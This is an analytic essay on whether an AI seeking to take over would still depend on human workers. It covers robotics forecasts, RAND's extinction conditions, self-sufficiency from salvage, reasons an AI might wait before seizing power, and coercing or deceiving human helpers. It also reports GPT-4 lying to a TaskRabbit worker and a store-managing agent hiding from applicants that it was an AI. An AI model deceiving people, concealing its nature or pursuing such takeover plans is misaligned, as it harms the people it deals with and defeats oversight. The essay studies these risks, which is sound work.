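Cotra's and Lee's forecasts differ partly because Cotra's also counts the possibility that superintelligent AI develops microscopic self-replicating machines first. Lee thinks developing them might take decades. Anyone who dismisses that possibility should therefore put a lower probability than Cotra's on robots being ready within ten years.

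Cotra and Lee largely agree that the things to watch are how many humanoid robots companies make, what the robots can do, and how much they cost to buy and repair. Cotra would forecast a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated for the next few years. She would also count it as progress if specialised machines took over more of chipmaking and power generation. Lee would give that little weight, and would still consider people essential unless the number of humanoids also grew quickly.

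### RAND's condition for extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. The report's lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute this by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet.

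The RAND team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that aim, controlled key physical systems, could persuade or deceive people, and could "survive and operate without human maintainers", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

The last of these matters because humanity would be hard to wipe out completely. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The AI would have to hunt down isolated groups after most of the people who ran the power stations had died. By then, according to the study as quoted in The Sociable, the infrastructure AI depends on today "would almost certainly shut down".

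RAND's condition is easier to meet than Cotra's. An AI that only had to outlast the last human survivors might need years of electricity, but it wouldn't have to make chips.

The condition also seems to fit some scenarios better than others. According to Vermeer, a few hundred megatons of the strongest greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, and they would stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The planet would go on heating even if the AI stopped running. For this scenario in particular, The Sociable lists large-scale manufacturing, concealment and intent as requirements, but not the ability to survive without people. Vermeer answers that wiping out humanity would take further action after society had begun to collapse. That is convincing for a pandemic, but less so for a planet already too hot to live on.

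### Starting again from salvage

Some people think that an AI could survive with far less than a working industrial economy. They imagine that everyone has died and one AI remains, as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip attached to a solar panel and controlling two robots. The robots could find more chips and solar panels to run more copies of the AI, and build more robots from scavenged parts.

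An AI that outlasted people would have a large supply of existing hardware. Many houses contain a usable graphics chip, and data centres contain many more. Solar panels can work for thirty years, and chips may last for decades if kept cool and free of dust. The robots could be crude, since students have built fingerless machines for about $20,000 that can cook a meal under a person's control. Making new chips would take the AI a long time, but with no people left, it would be under no pressure to finish quickly.

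An AI could also use a simpler chip industry than the present one, which companies have designed to minimize cost. For example, electron-beam lithography, which draws circuit patterns with a beam of electrons, is far too slow for mass production. But the machines are much easier to build than the most advanced lithography machines in use, and an AI that could wait longer for its chips could fill warehouses with them.

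Critics reply that all this equipment depends on the civilisation that made it. They expect that the grid would collapse within days or weeks, other machines would fail within months, and the AI would run out of working parts long before it could make new ones. One critic guesses that AI systems in this position would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to produce robots again.

The grid objection is strong against an AI in a large data centre, but it doesn't apply to an AI with its own solar panels. When the defenders pointed this out, at least one critic conceded that such an AI could rebuild, slowly and painfully. No calculation supports the guess of 300 years or more.

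The salvage argument has its own weak point, which is that it assumes one chip can run an AI as capable as von Neumann. Today's most capable models run on many chips linked together. A powerful AI chip draws up to about a kilowatt, and a household solar panel averages less than a tenth of that over a day and night. Even one such chip would need ten panels or more, plus batteries for the night, and someone would have to wire them up. If a single copy of the AI needs dozens of chips, a pair of robots would have to do a great deal of this work before they could run a second copy.

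The robots are also the least durable items on the list, because their motors and gears wear out, while panels and chips have no moving parts. Stripping broken robots for parts would keep some of the others running, but the total would shrink. To increase their numbers, the robots would have to make motors and bearings, or find enough in old cars and washing machines, before too many of them failed. The cooking robots had human operators, so they show what a cheap body can do under human control, but they don't show that an AI could use one to build another robot.

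Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a 2016 paper from NASA's Kennedy Space Center on a similar problem, starting a self-sustaining industry on the Moon (Clark, in *Import AI 480*). The plan would send between 12 and 41 tonnes of machinery, make crude metals and solar cells first, and work up to more advanced products over a few decades. The lighter version would produce an industry about a hundredth of the size and delay its benefits by eight years.

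The paper supports the idea that a small beginning can be enough. It also predicts that the first locally made chips would be worse than those from Earth but adequate. However, its robots depend on deliveries. From the third generation of equipment, lunar factories make the robots' frames, but Earth still sends the motors, cameras, sensors and computers, and electronics are the last thing the settlement learns to make. On an empty Earth, salvage would have to replace those deliveries. There would be far more of it than any rocket could carry, but it would be ageing, and nobody would send replacements.

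The salvage argument matters for Cotra's condition because, if it is right, an AI might need very little infrastructure to count as self-sufficient. A few capable robots and some solar panels might be enough, in which case the number of automated factories would be a poor measure of how close the danger is. The argument is still a thought experiment, but researchers could test part of it by giving robots a scrapyard and seeing whether they could build a working copy of themselves.

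### Reasons to wait

An AI that wants to keep running and still needs people to do so has a reason not to kill them. It may have a reason not to rebel at all, since people are already trying to build the robots it would need. If it behaved well for another ten years, companies might voluntarily give it control of an automated economy.

An AI could also take power early and keep people working. Lee thinks AI-directed labour could in principle sustain a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. The RAND study barely covers this possibility because it is about extinction. An AI that already had firm control could keep people alive while they were useful and gradually replace them, but their usefulness would protect only as many as the AI needed.

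Waiting has risks for the AI too. Its developers might discover what it wanted, retrain it or replace it with a newer model, and a rival AI might act first. Dependence on people makes an early attempt less likely to succeed, but an AI that expected to be gone within a year might still make one because it would have no chance later.

Building robots in secret would be difficult. The forum post on robotic infrastructure describes an AI that controls one country through human puppets and has robots build more robots there. The author guesses this would take about a year, with chip factories as the hardest part. The country would be most open to attack during that year. Hiding everything underground would help, but would also cut the robots off from sunlight. Cotra suggests that people could watch for signs that an AI is trying to become less dependent on them, because an AI that meant to take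 over soon would probably be doing so.

An AI that waited would give no such sign, and ordinary commerce would supply the robots. Cotra expects a confusing period in which machines do most of the work, people still do some tasks, and nobody knows whether those people are replaceable. People might lose skills in the meantime. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that if robots take over repair work, too few trained people may be left to restore essential services after an attack.

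Governments could try to preserve AI's dependence on people. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, proposed considering a ban on robots that can mend power lines or replace servers, partly so that computers would "still need us to maintain them". Vermeer and colleagues favour a milder policy of steering manufacturers towards specialised robots and banning only the most dangerous combinations of abilities. Specialised robots would leave people the odd jobs that Lee describes. But general-purpose robots would be valuable, and Vermeer and colleagues found few, if any, broad restrictions that wouldn't risk harming a country's economic competitiveness.

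## Arguments and history on keeping skilled people as helpers

An AI that had taken power but whose robots couldn't splice a cable might keep people who could. It would then depend on those people, but its robots' lack of dexterity wouldn't stop it from ruling. Cotra considers this kind of takeover possible and adds that AIs might manipulate or coerce some of the people they needed, perhaps in secret.

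AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself, and considers the objection that the AI could keep skilled people as helpers. It replies that the AI would need cooperation from everyone with the relevant skills. These people live all over the world and may have little in common politically, so they would be much harder to win over than a small group of the AI's choosing. This reply overstates the number of people required, since most trades have more members than an AI would need. But the AI would still have to find enough of them in each trade and place, and give them some reason to work.

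### Paid, deceived, coerced and willing helpers

An AI that pays its workers needs money they will accept, and shops and farms that still sell goods for it, so a good part of the ordinary economy has to survive the takeover. Paid workers come to work without being guarded, but they can quit, and some would refuse to work at any wage for an AI that had seized power.

Deception works only if the job looks innocent and the workers don't share what they know with each other. An AI openly in charge could no longer pose as an ordinary client, but it could still hide what a particular part was for. German arms factories in the Second World War often hid this from forced labourers because they feared sabotage, according to Bildung NS-Zwangsarbeit's *Workplaces and Working Conditions*. The labourers still knew they were making weapons for use against their own countries.

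Coercion requires a threat that workers believe and some means of carrying it out. An AI could watch every worker on camera at all hours, but cameras can't stop anyone from walking out. The AI would need armed machines, control of the workers' food, or human guards, whom it would also have to pay, deceive, coerce or persuade.

Willing helpers want the AI to rule, or prefer it to their previous government. They need the least supervision and could guard the other helpers. However, the AI can't choose their trades, so even a large group of them may lack essential skills, such as repairing power transformers.

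Many people would fit none of these descriptions neatly. An engineer at a power station might detest the AI and still go to work, because her own town needs electricity. A strike would also hurt the strikers, since line workers who shut down the grid to stop the AI's data centres would cut off power to hospitals too.

### How many people an AI would need

Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, and Lee agreed, but they disagree about how far that number could fall. Cotra thinks a future AI population might run on millions of robots and only thousands of people, who would do the odd jobs left over in almost fully automated factories. Lee expects the AI to need at least millions of people, and perhaps hundreds of millions, because so many of the jobs are scattered around the world. He also points out that an AI that needed only a thousand human bodies could instead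 use humanoid robots that broke down every week, and keep repairing or replacing them.

The table applies these numbers to a world of 8 billion people. The last column assumes that the United States, with about 340 million people, supplies its proportional share.

| People the AI needs | Share of humanity | Number of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | about 40 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 | about 4,000 |
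| 10 million | 1 in 800 | about 400,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 80 | about 4 million |

An AI that needs only 1,000 people can find them even if almost everybody refuses. As Cotra and Lee discuss, a few coerced people or willing defectors matter a great deal once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds. An AI that needs ten million workers, about the population of Portugal, couldn't hide them, and it would struggle to guard them individually or stop them from organising.

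The dexterity bottleneck is therefore a matter of degree. Each job that robots learn to do reduces the number of people whose cooperation the AI has to secure, even while it still needs some.

Recruitment would be harder than the shares make it look, because the AI needs people with particular skills. Suppose that 50,000 people know how to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines running and the AI needs 5,000 of them. It would have to win over one in ten of a small group, many of whom know each other. The workers also need support. If each depends on three other people for food, medicine and housing, 10 million workers require a total population of 40 million.

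On the other hand, the AI doesn't need all of its skilled helpers at once. AI Impacts estimates that an AI chip works for five to seven years, much less than the salvage argument assumes. Even on that estimate, the AI could spend several years recruiting chipmakers.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Recruiting 10 million people is much easier if they don't need particular skills. An AI could then use almost anyone with working hands, provided it could give them the right instructions.

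The philosopher Michael Polanyi distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which they can show only in practice. A bread recipe gives the quantities, but a baker judges by touch when to stop kneading and may be unable to explain what she is feeling for. The blog Wyclif's Dust observes that even mathematicians rely on tacit tricks and skilled physical work involves far more of them.

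Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan have practical knowledge, such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. The survivors would have billions of dexterous hands but lack this knowledge. AI Impacts similarly argues that perfect mechanical hands wouldn't by themselves give robots the skills they need.

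Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese expert's job is profitable. She adds that AI systems may become good enough learners to work it out from the textbooks and by trial and error.

Her first reply is more convincing for chip factories than for their many suppliers, who, as the interviewer Clara Collier suggests, have less to gain from automation. The second reply depends on how much is lost with each error. A silicon wafer spends months in the factory, and a mistake in an early step may not show up until much later, so even a very quick learner would have to wait to learn from some of its mistakes.

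In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, Lee argues that knowledge matters at least as much as computing power for most important tasks. Because one kind of knowledge can't replace another, he expects many AIs with different strengths and no single AI that is better than people at everything. This is a stronger argument against one all-knowing system than against a group of AIs that share what they know.

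### Moving chipmaking skills to Arizona

TSMC has had to teach some of this knowledge to a new workforce. In April 2021, hundreds of young American engineers began arriving in Tainan to train for 12 to 18 months before working at its first Arizona factory, according to AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022).

The training wasn't enough. In July 2023, TSMC postponed mass production until 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to get the factory ready, and its chairman said he might fly in engineers from Taiwan (Gordon, 2023, *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers*). TSMC relocated hundreds of Taiwanese workers and their families to Arizona over about two years. Rest of World interviewed more than 20 current and former employees and found that the company was struggling to reconcile two sets of working habits.

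The results then improved sharply. By October 2024, three and a half years after the first trainees reached Tainan, the factory's yield (the share of its chips without defects) was 4% better than at comparable sites in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*.

Some of the delay had little to do with tacit knowledge. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) also mentions safety and management problems, and a dispute with construction unions. Industry Today's *TSMC's Arizona Lesson for Manufacturers* blames behaviour, and repeats a complaint that when a machine breaks at 1 a.m., Taiwanese staff fix it at 2 a.m. and Americans fix it the next morning. An AI running around the clock could diagnose the fault at once, but it would still need someone on site to fix the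 machine.

The Arizona factory is good evidence that people can transfer tacit knowledge within a few years, but it doesn't test Lee's thought experiment, because the experts were alive, willing to teach and prepared to move. The factory also had a working model to copy. A TSMC executive in *TSMC in the US* was confident that the company could reproduce established Taiwanese production in America, but not that it could start up its newest technology there. An AI in power could therefore save years by keeping a few hundred cooperative experts.

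### Comparative advantage and the cost of keeping people

Robots would presumably keep improving after a takeover. Some economists' reasoning suggests people would still be worth employing even if machines became better at everything, because of comparative advantage.

Suppose a robot can inspect ten pumps an hour or repair two, while a person can inspect one or repair one. The robot is faster at both jobs. But in the time each takes to repair a pump, the robot could inspect five and the person only one. If the person does one repair instead of an inspection, and the robot does five inspections instead of a repair, they repair as many pumps as before and inspect four more.

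The principle shows who should do which job, but it doesn't guarantee that the job pays enough to live on, as Barnett (2025) emphasises in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. In the example, an hour of the person's repair work saves half an hour of robot time. If feeding and housing her uses resources worth more than that for each hour she works, the AI loses by keeping her. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people to horses, which we still keep, largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than when we used them for hauling.

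Barnett shows how pay could fall that far. In a standard model, output is *AL*<sup>*a*</sup>*K*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *A* is the level of technology, *L* the amount of labour and *K* the amount of capital, such as factories and roads. The wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is *aAL*<sup>*a*−1</sup>*K*<sup>*b*</sup>. If *a* is 0.6 and AI multiplies the labour supply by a hundred and nothing else changes, the wage drops to about a sixth.

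In reality AI would also add capital and improve technology, which Barnett thinks could hold wages up for many years. He expects that to end eventually, because technology has physical limits and the supply of land is fixed. Land that grows food could be used to power computers instead, and people might no longer earn enough to compete for it. He gives a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

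Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a milder conclusion. In his model, once AI can do all work, a worker earns the value of the computing power that would be needed to do her work. Wages stay above zero and on average exceed those before AI, even as labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. But Restrepo assumes that computing power can grow without limit, and he leaves out the competition for land that produces Barnett's result.

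Both models assume that AI can already do physical work. Until it can, people are in a much stronger position. Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy production and infrastructure maintenance as likely examples. If no robot can repair a power line, a person who can is worth some part of everything the line supplies, which is far more than her upkeep. This protects her only until robots can do the repair.

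These are also models of markets, and an AI in power needn't trade. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem shows two parties do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone, but doesn't rule out that one would do even better by killing the other and taking what they own. That is a serious worry for anyone who owns land or chips. It applies less to skills, because an AI can't take an electrician's skill by killing her, although it might force her to use it.

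*What will remain for people to do* gives two further reasons why people might keep some work: customers may prefer a human touch, and society may want human judgement in moral decisions. Neither reason would apply much after a takeover, because the AI would decide what to produce and who makes moral decisions.

### Craftsmen under the Mongols

The thirteenth-century Mongols were few and lacked many of the skills their conquests required, including the engineering to break into walled cities. They made up for this by collecting people who had those skills. Robinson's *Mongolian Migration and the Ming's Place in Eurasia* describes research by the historian Thomas Allsen on how the Mongols moved artisans and technicians across the empire, often as entire communities.

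Allsen's *The Circulation of Military Technology in the Mongolian Empire* draws on the early fourteenth-century writer Rashid al-Din to describe how the early Mongol empire organized its weapon-makers. Some bowyers, arrow-makers and swordsmiths belonged to particular cities, while others worked in factories directly under the Mongol courts. All of them received pay, at least in principle, through payment orders drawn on the provinces.

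So rulers can keep power for generations while other people supply skills that the rulers lack. But the Mongols were expert horsemen and archers who could punish a disobedient city themselves, whereas an AI without capable robots would need someone else to do it.

### Forced labour in German war industry

Nazi Germany's use of foreign labour provides much better figures on how people work for rulers they hate. Spoerer (2010), in *Forced Labor in the Third Reich*, estimates that about 13.5 million foreign civilians, prisoners of war and camp prisoners were brought to Germany, at most a fifth of them voluntarily.

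German officials first tried to recruit Western Europeans by promising them the same wages as Germans. Unemployment was rising in the occupied countries, but only a small percentage of industrial workers accepted. The officials then shut down local firms and cut food stamps for the families of people who failed to register. When that also did not bring in enough workers, they conscripted whole age groups in France, and in Poland and the Soviet Union they seized people from villages, cafés and cinemas. An AI that planned to rely on paid helpers after a violent takeover might run into the same reluctance.

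Spoerer (2020), in *Did Firms Profit from Concentration Camp Labour?*, gathers estimates that male camp prisoners forced to work in factories produced about 40 to 60% as much as German workers, and those on building sites about a third as much. Firms paid the state a fee for each prisoner. For a skilled metalworker, the fee was 45% of a German's hourly wage, which was roughly what his work was worth. For a mason, it was 59%, which was more than his work was worth. Spoerer concludes that prisoners were on average only slightly cheaper than German workers, if at all.

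Many firms wanted prisoners anyway. Spoerer found 18 well-documented cases in which private firms took the initiative in getting them, and only one in which the authorities had probably forced a firm to accept them. By then there were hardly any free workers left to hire. An AI without capable robots would be in a similar position, and might accept a third of normal output if the alternative was none.

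The regime itself caused much of the loss. Starving prisoners saved their strength by working as little as possible, and driving them harder would have taken far more guards. Better food and higher pay raised output disproportionately, as officials eventually recognised, but racial ideology and corrupt camp staff hindered improvements. An AI that cared only about output would have no reason to starve its workers, so it could probably get more from them than these figures suggest.

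Sabotage was rarer than the German security agencies had feared. After the war, a former security official estimated that foreigners had committed about 6,800 acts of sabotage a year. Germany had nearly 9 million foreign workers towards the end of the war, so this is about one act a year for every 1,300 workers. The estimate leaves out sabotage that the authorities didn't notice, and they were least likely to notice it when it succeeded. At the underground Mittelwerk factory, prisoners who believed that the V-1 and V-2 missiles might decide the war formed an international resistance organisation and sabotaged production. Many of the missiles missed their targets, but Spoerer doesn't establish how many failed because of sabotage.

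The case of the Mittelwerk prisoners suggests that an AI relying on unwilling chipmakers would risk sabotage. The chipmakers would know that the AI's survival depended on their work, which would give them a motive to do it badly. They would also have the opportunity, because the work is precise and hard to inspect.

Skill helped some prisoners in Nazi Germany survive by making them harder to replace, but it didn't free them or give them any say in how the country was run. At IG Farben's site at Monowitz, near Auschwitz, between 23,000 and 30,000 of about 35,000 prisoners died, and the company exchanged those who fell ill for new ones. Death rates were markedly lower in factory production, where even simple jobs took up to several weeks to learn and employers didn't want to lose the people they had trained. The businessmen Berthold Beitz and Oskar Schindler used this argument to protect Jewish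 workers from the SS.

### How an AI's position would differ

German employers had German foremen, guards and engineers, who knew how to do most of the work and could tell when somebody was doing it badly. An AI might have the engineering knowledge and could supervise every worker individually, which no German factory could afford. But it would be weaker when it needed tacit knowledge to judge the work or had to punish a worker physically.

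Germany soon stopped guarding most camps for civilian workers from the Soviet Union, because the workers had nowhere to go while their homelands were occupied or beyond the front. Workers under an AI that controlled the whole world would have even fewer places to flee to. Foreign workers in Germany could at least hope that Allied armies would free them, as happened within a few years. Workers under a worldwide AI government could expect no such army, so they might give up, or they might decide that they had to resist on their own.

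Germany needed its forced workers for less than six years, but an AI would need helpers until robots could replace them, which might take fifty years on Lee's median forecast. In that case, it would have to train a second generation of electricians and chipmakers, and people who hated the AI could refuse to pass on what they knew.

However, skilled people might find it hard to keep their knowledge from an AI they worked for. A Mongol ruler couldn't learn swordsmithing just by watching his smiths, but an AI could record every movement of a technician's hands, along with the machine's settings and the result, and use the recordings to train her replacement. She could slow this down by working badly or leaving out a trick, but if she did her job well, she would gradually give away the knowledge that protected her.

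## Trials and records of people working under AI direction

An AI that had recorded a technician's skills might not need robots to use them, because it could tell a person what to do one step at a time. Kokotajlo described this to Rodriguez as hiring people who know nothing about construction and coaching them by phone, down to where each part goes and which way round. The AI would have to find these people, instruct them well and keep them cooperating, and it might succeed at one of these tasks but not the others.

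### The tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) multiply three factors to estimate that AI-directed labour could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over the work. They wrote the paper, *The Industrial Explosion*, for the research group Forethought and call it a rough research note. In their scenario, the AI watches and advises each worker, and also uses the recordings to improve whole factories and coordinates large projects.

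| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better workers | about 2x | Two studies of output per worker, mostly in manual jobs. Someone three standard deviations above average produces 1.6 or 1.9 times the average. |
| Better-run firms | about 3x | Three papers on differences between firms. A gain of two standard deviations multiplies productivity by 1.7 to 3.7. |
| More manual workers | about 2x | No study. People whose office jobs AI has taken over switch to manual work. |

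A standard deviation measures how spread out a group is. If output follows a bell curve, about one worker in 700 is at least three standard deviations above average. The factors multiply to twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about ten.

The last factor is the weakest. No study supports it, and it assumes the new workers would have machines and materials to work with. Steelworks and chemical plants already run day and night, so a second set of workers would add little there, although they could help with repair and maintenance. This factor also doesn't help an AI that is short of helpers, because it adds people without making each one more productive. Without it, the estimate falls to about sixfold.

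The other two factors probably overlap. Some firms do better because they employ better workers, so multiplying the factors counts part of that advantage twice. Well-run firms may also own better machines, which advice alone can't supply. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by using two standard deviations for firms instead of three. Multiplying the lowest figures for workers and firms gives only 2.7.

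The estimate for better workers also assumes that instructions can turn an average worker into one of the best, though some of the difference between them must come from strength, practice and effort. The true figure could also be higher, because Davidson and Hadshar think AI might push people beyond today's best workers. Several trials have tested how much AI instruction helps people with practical work.

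### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial, run by the research group Active Site, of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly chose 77 to have the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants received goals but no instructions, had to work out which equipment and materials to use, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

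Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group usually did somewhat better on individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest gain was in a task that depends on clean technique and judging by eye, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

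In the group without AI, 55% learned the task from videos, web pages and their own mistakes. People normally learn this kind of tacit knowledge from a mentor, and Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find the task difficult.

Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The uncertainty range is 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. They had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the main sequence. So few people in either group did that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

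Part of the problem was that models often recommended the wrong materials for one task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. The AI group first requested materials sooner, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people learn manual work better by watching than by reading.

AI seems to help novices much more with computer work than with physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models beat those without on seven of eight sets of computer-based tests. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better still working alone, but an AI can't leave out the novice when it needs the novice's hands.

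The laboratory trial is only an indirect test of AI-directed labour, because the participants decided when to ask for help. The models didn't watch them work, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. An AI that watched constantly and interrupted might do better. The models are also well over a year old, and two experiments at Anthropic show how much can change in that time.

### Programming a robot dog

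In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly divided eight of its employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave each team a four-legged robot. Only one team could use Anthropic's model, Claude. The teams had a day to make their robots fetch a beach ball. They began with the manufacturer's controller, then wrote their own programs to steer the robots, and finally tried to make the robots fetch the ball by themselves.

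The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed some false information online, gave up on the easiest method and made so little progress that the organisers gave them a hint.

Claude did not prevent simple mistakes. Claude's team told the robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot before it hit anything.

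A comparison of two teams on one day is weak evidence. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so those who lost access to it may have struggled more than people who had never had it. Claude helped mainly with programming, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether AI can teach people manual skills.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) tested a newer Claude model on the same robot less than a year later, without a human team. A researcher connected the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The model took less than ten minutes on the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with three hours for the team with Claude and six for the team without it.

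The model still could not fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it controlled the pushes poorly. People using the handheld controller learned to nudge the ball home after some practice, because they could see it drifting and adjust the next push. The newer model no longer needed human help with the programming, but people were still better at steering the robot by hand.

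### Instructions that follow the worker

Some researchers have built systems that watch people work, which is closer to what Davidson and Hadshar imagine. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one in a headset that shows wearers each step, answers their questions and intervenes when they do a step out of order. Twelve students made tea and two snacks and applied a tourniquet. They did each task under three conditions, in varying orders: with the headset, with paper instructions, and with only a short description of the goal.

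On first attempts, people succeeded 70% of the time with the headset, 29% with paper and 20% unaided. The headset was slower, averaging 187 seconds against 144 for paper. People who had started with the headset later succeeded in 67% of their unaided attempts, compared with 50% for those who had started with paper. This suggests that they had learned something and weren't just following instructions, but with only twelve participants, a few failures could change these percentages a lot.

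The headset's designers had also stored the steps of every task in advance, and their more accurate vision software needed training on each task. An AI directing repairs would often lack this preparation. The trial therefore shows that AI can deliver known instructions well, but not that it can work out what to do when an unfamiliar pump breaks.

Two other trials found gains from guidance. In *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026), 29 scrub nurses assembled surgical instruments during a simulated operation. They were faster with a headset than with a paper manual, and their average rating of the mental effort fell from 76 to 43 out of 100. The nurses who benefited had used the instruments in fewer than four real operations. In *Snap, Segment, Deploy* (2025), nine people's average time on an assembly job fell from 542 to 219 seconds with a wearable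 assistant, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

The result for nurses matters for the tenfold estimate. If guidance mainly helps beginners, it may raise them to the level of an ordinary worker without making ordinary workers as good as the best. That would still be very useful to an AI that had to replace its trained staff with whoever was available.

Instructions also depend on somebody noticing mistakes. *Lost in Instructions* (2026) followed blind people as they assembled and fixed household products using instructions that AI had rewritten. They got less than half of the work right, and AI failures took up much of their time. Sighted people can make up for a vague instruction by looking at the parts, so their success may hide how poor the instructions are.

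An AI could check a person's work through a camera, but not always reliably. In one test from *Omni-Life* (2026), a person building a toy excavator asked an AI assistant to watch and point out any errors. The assistant commented within a second of the start, but said nothing when the builder put the arm on backwards. One failure doesn't show how often this happens, but Kokotajlo expects a superintelligent AI to correct exactly this kind of error.

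### Finding people to hire

The idea of an AI hiring somebody became well known in 2023, when the Alignment Research Center tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get help with one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The test showed that GPT-4 could briefly deceive a stranger, but it did not show that GPT-4 could hire people unaided, because a researcher was operating the website for it.

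In February 2026, two software engineers launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical jobs. Semafor's *ai agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. Semafor also says the site had more than 11,000 job advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour.

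That figure probably counts places for workers rather than separate jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every active public listing on 20 February and found 303, with 12,049 places in total. A single listing might offer 500 people a dollar each to do something on social media. Clients had posted about a third of the listings through software rather than the ordinary web page. An AI may have written these, but a person could have used the same software.

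Workers were easy to find. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and the 303 listings attracted almost 51,000 applications. Completed work was much rarer. Clients had marked 37 listings as complete, and 35 of those showed every worker slot as unfilled. One of the researchers applied for a job, did the task and sent proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter who looked for work on the site also earned nothing.

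The market still looked thin three months later. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks advertised at the end of May, all but one on RentAHuman. Clients had already cancelled more than half. Only 72 had a label identifying the client as an agent or bot. About half of all tasks required physical action, and 37% asked for a photograph as proof. An AI can check a photograph without anyone at the site, but a photograph of a closed pump housing doesn't show whether the worker fitted the seal properly.

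An AI with money can easily find people for small jobs, but these listings don't show whether it could find a transformer engineer or anyone willing to take a serious risk. They do suggest that it could hide that it was an AI. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of the 303 listings labelled the client as human, including every listing posted through software, so workers had no reliable way of telling who or what they were working for.

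### AI agents as shop managers

For longer jobs, an employer must keep workers as well as find them. In April 2026, Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card.

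Luna recruited the staff itself. It advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. Its reasoning was that telling them would put off good applicants. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent at an Andon Labs café also hired a barista without human help.

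However, the San Francisco staff legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay and can overrule Luna, so they took much less risk than someone who relied on an AI for their wages.

Luna was much worse at managing its staff than at hiring them. The day after the shop opened, it lost the rota and emailed all the employees asking if somebody could come in. It also approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. After about four months, it had lost $62,000. An employee, Kaia Rivera, called Luna the most lenient boss she had ever had, but said she had to "boss the boss" because it forgot things.

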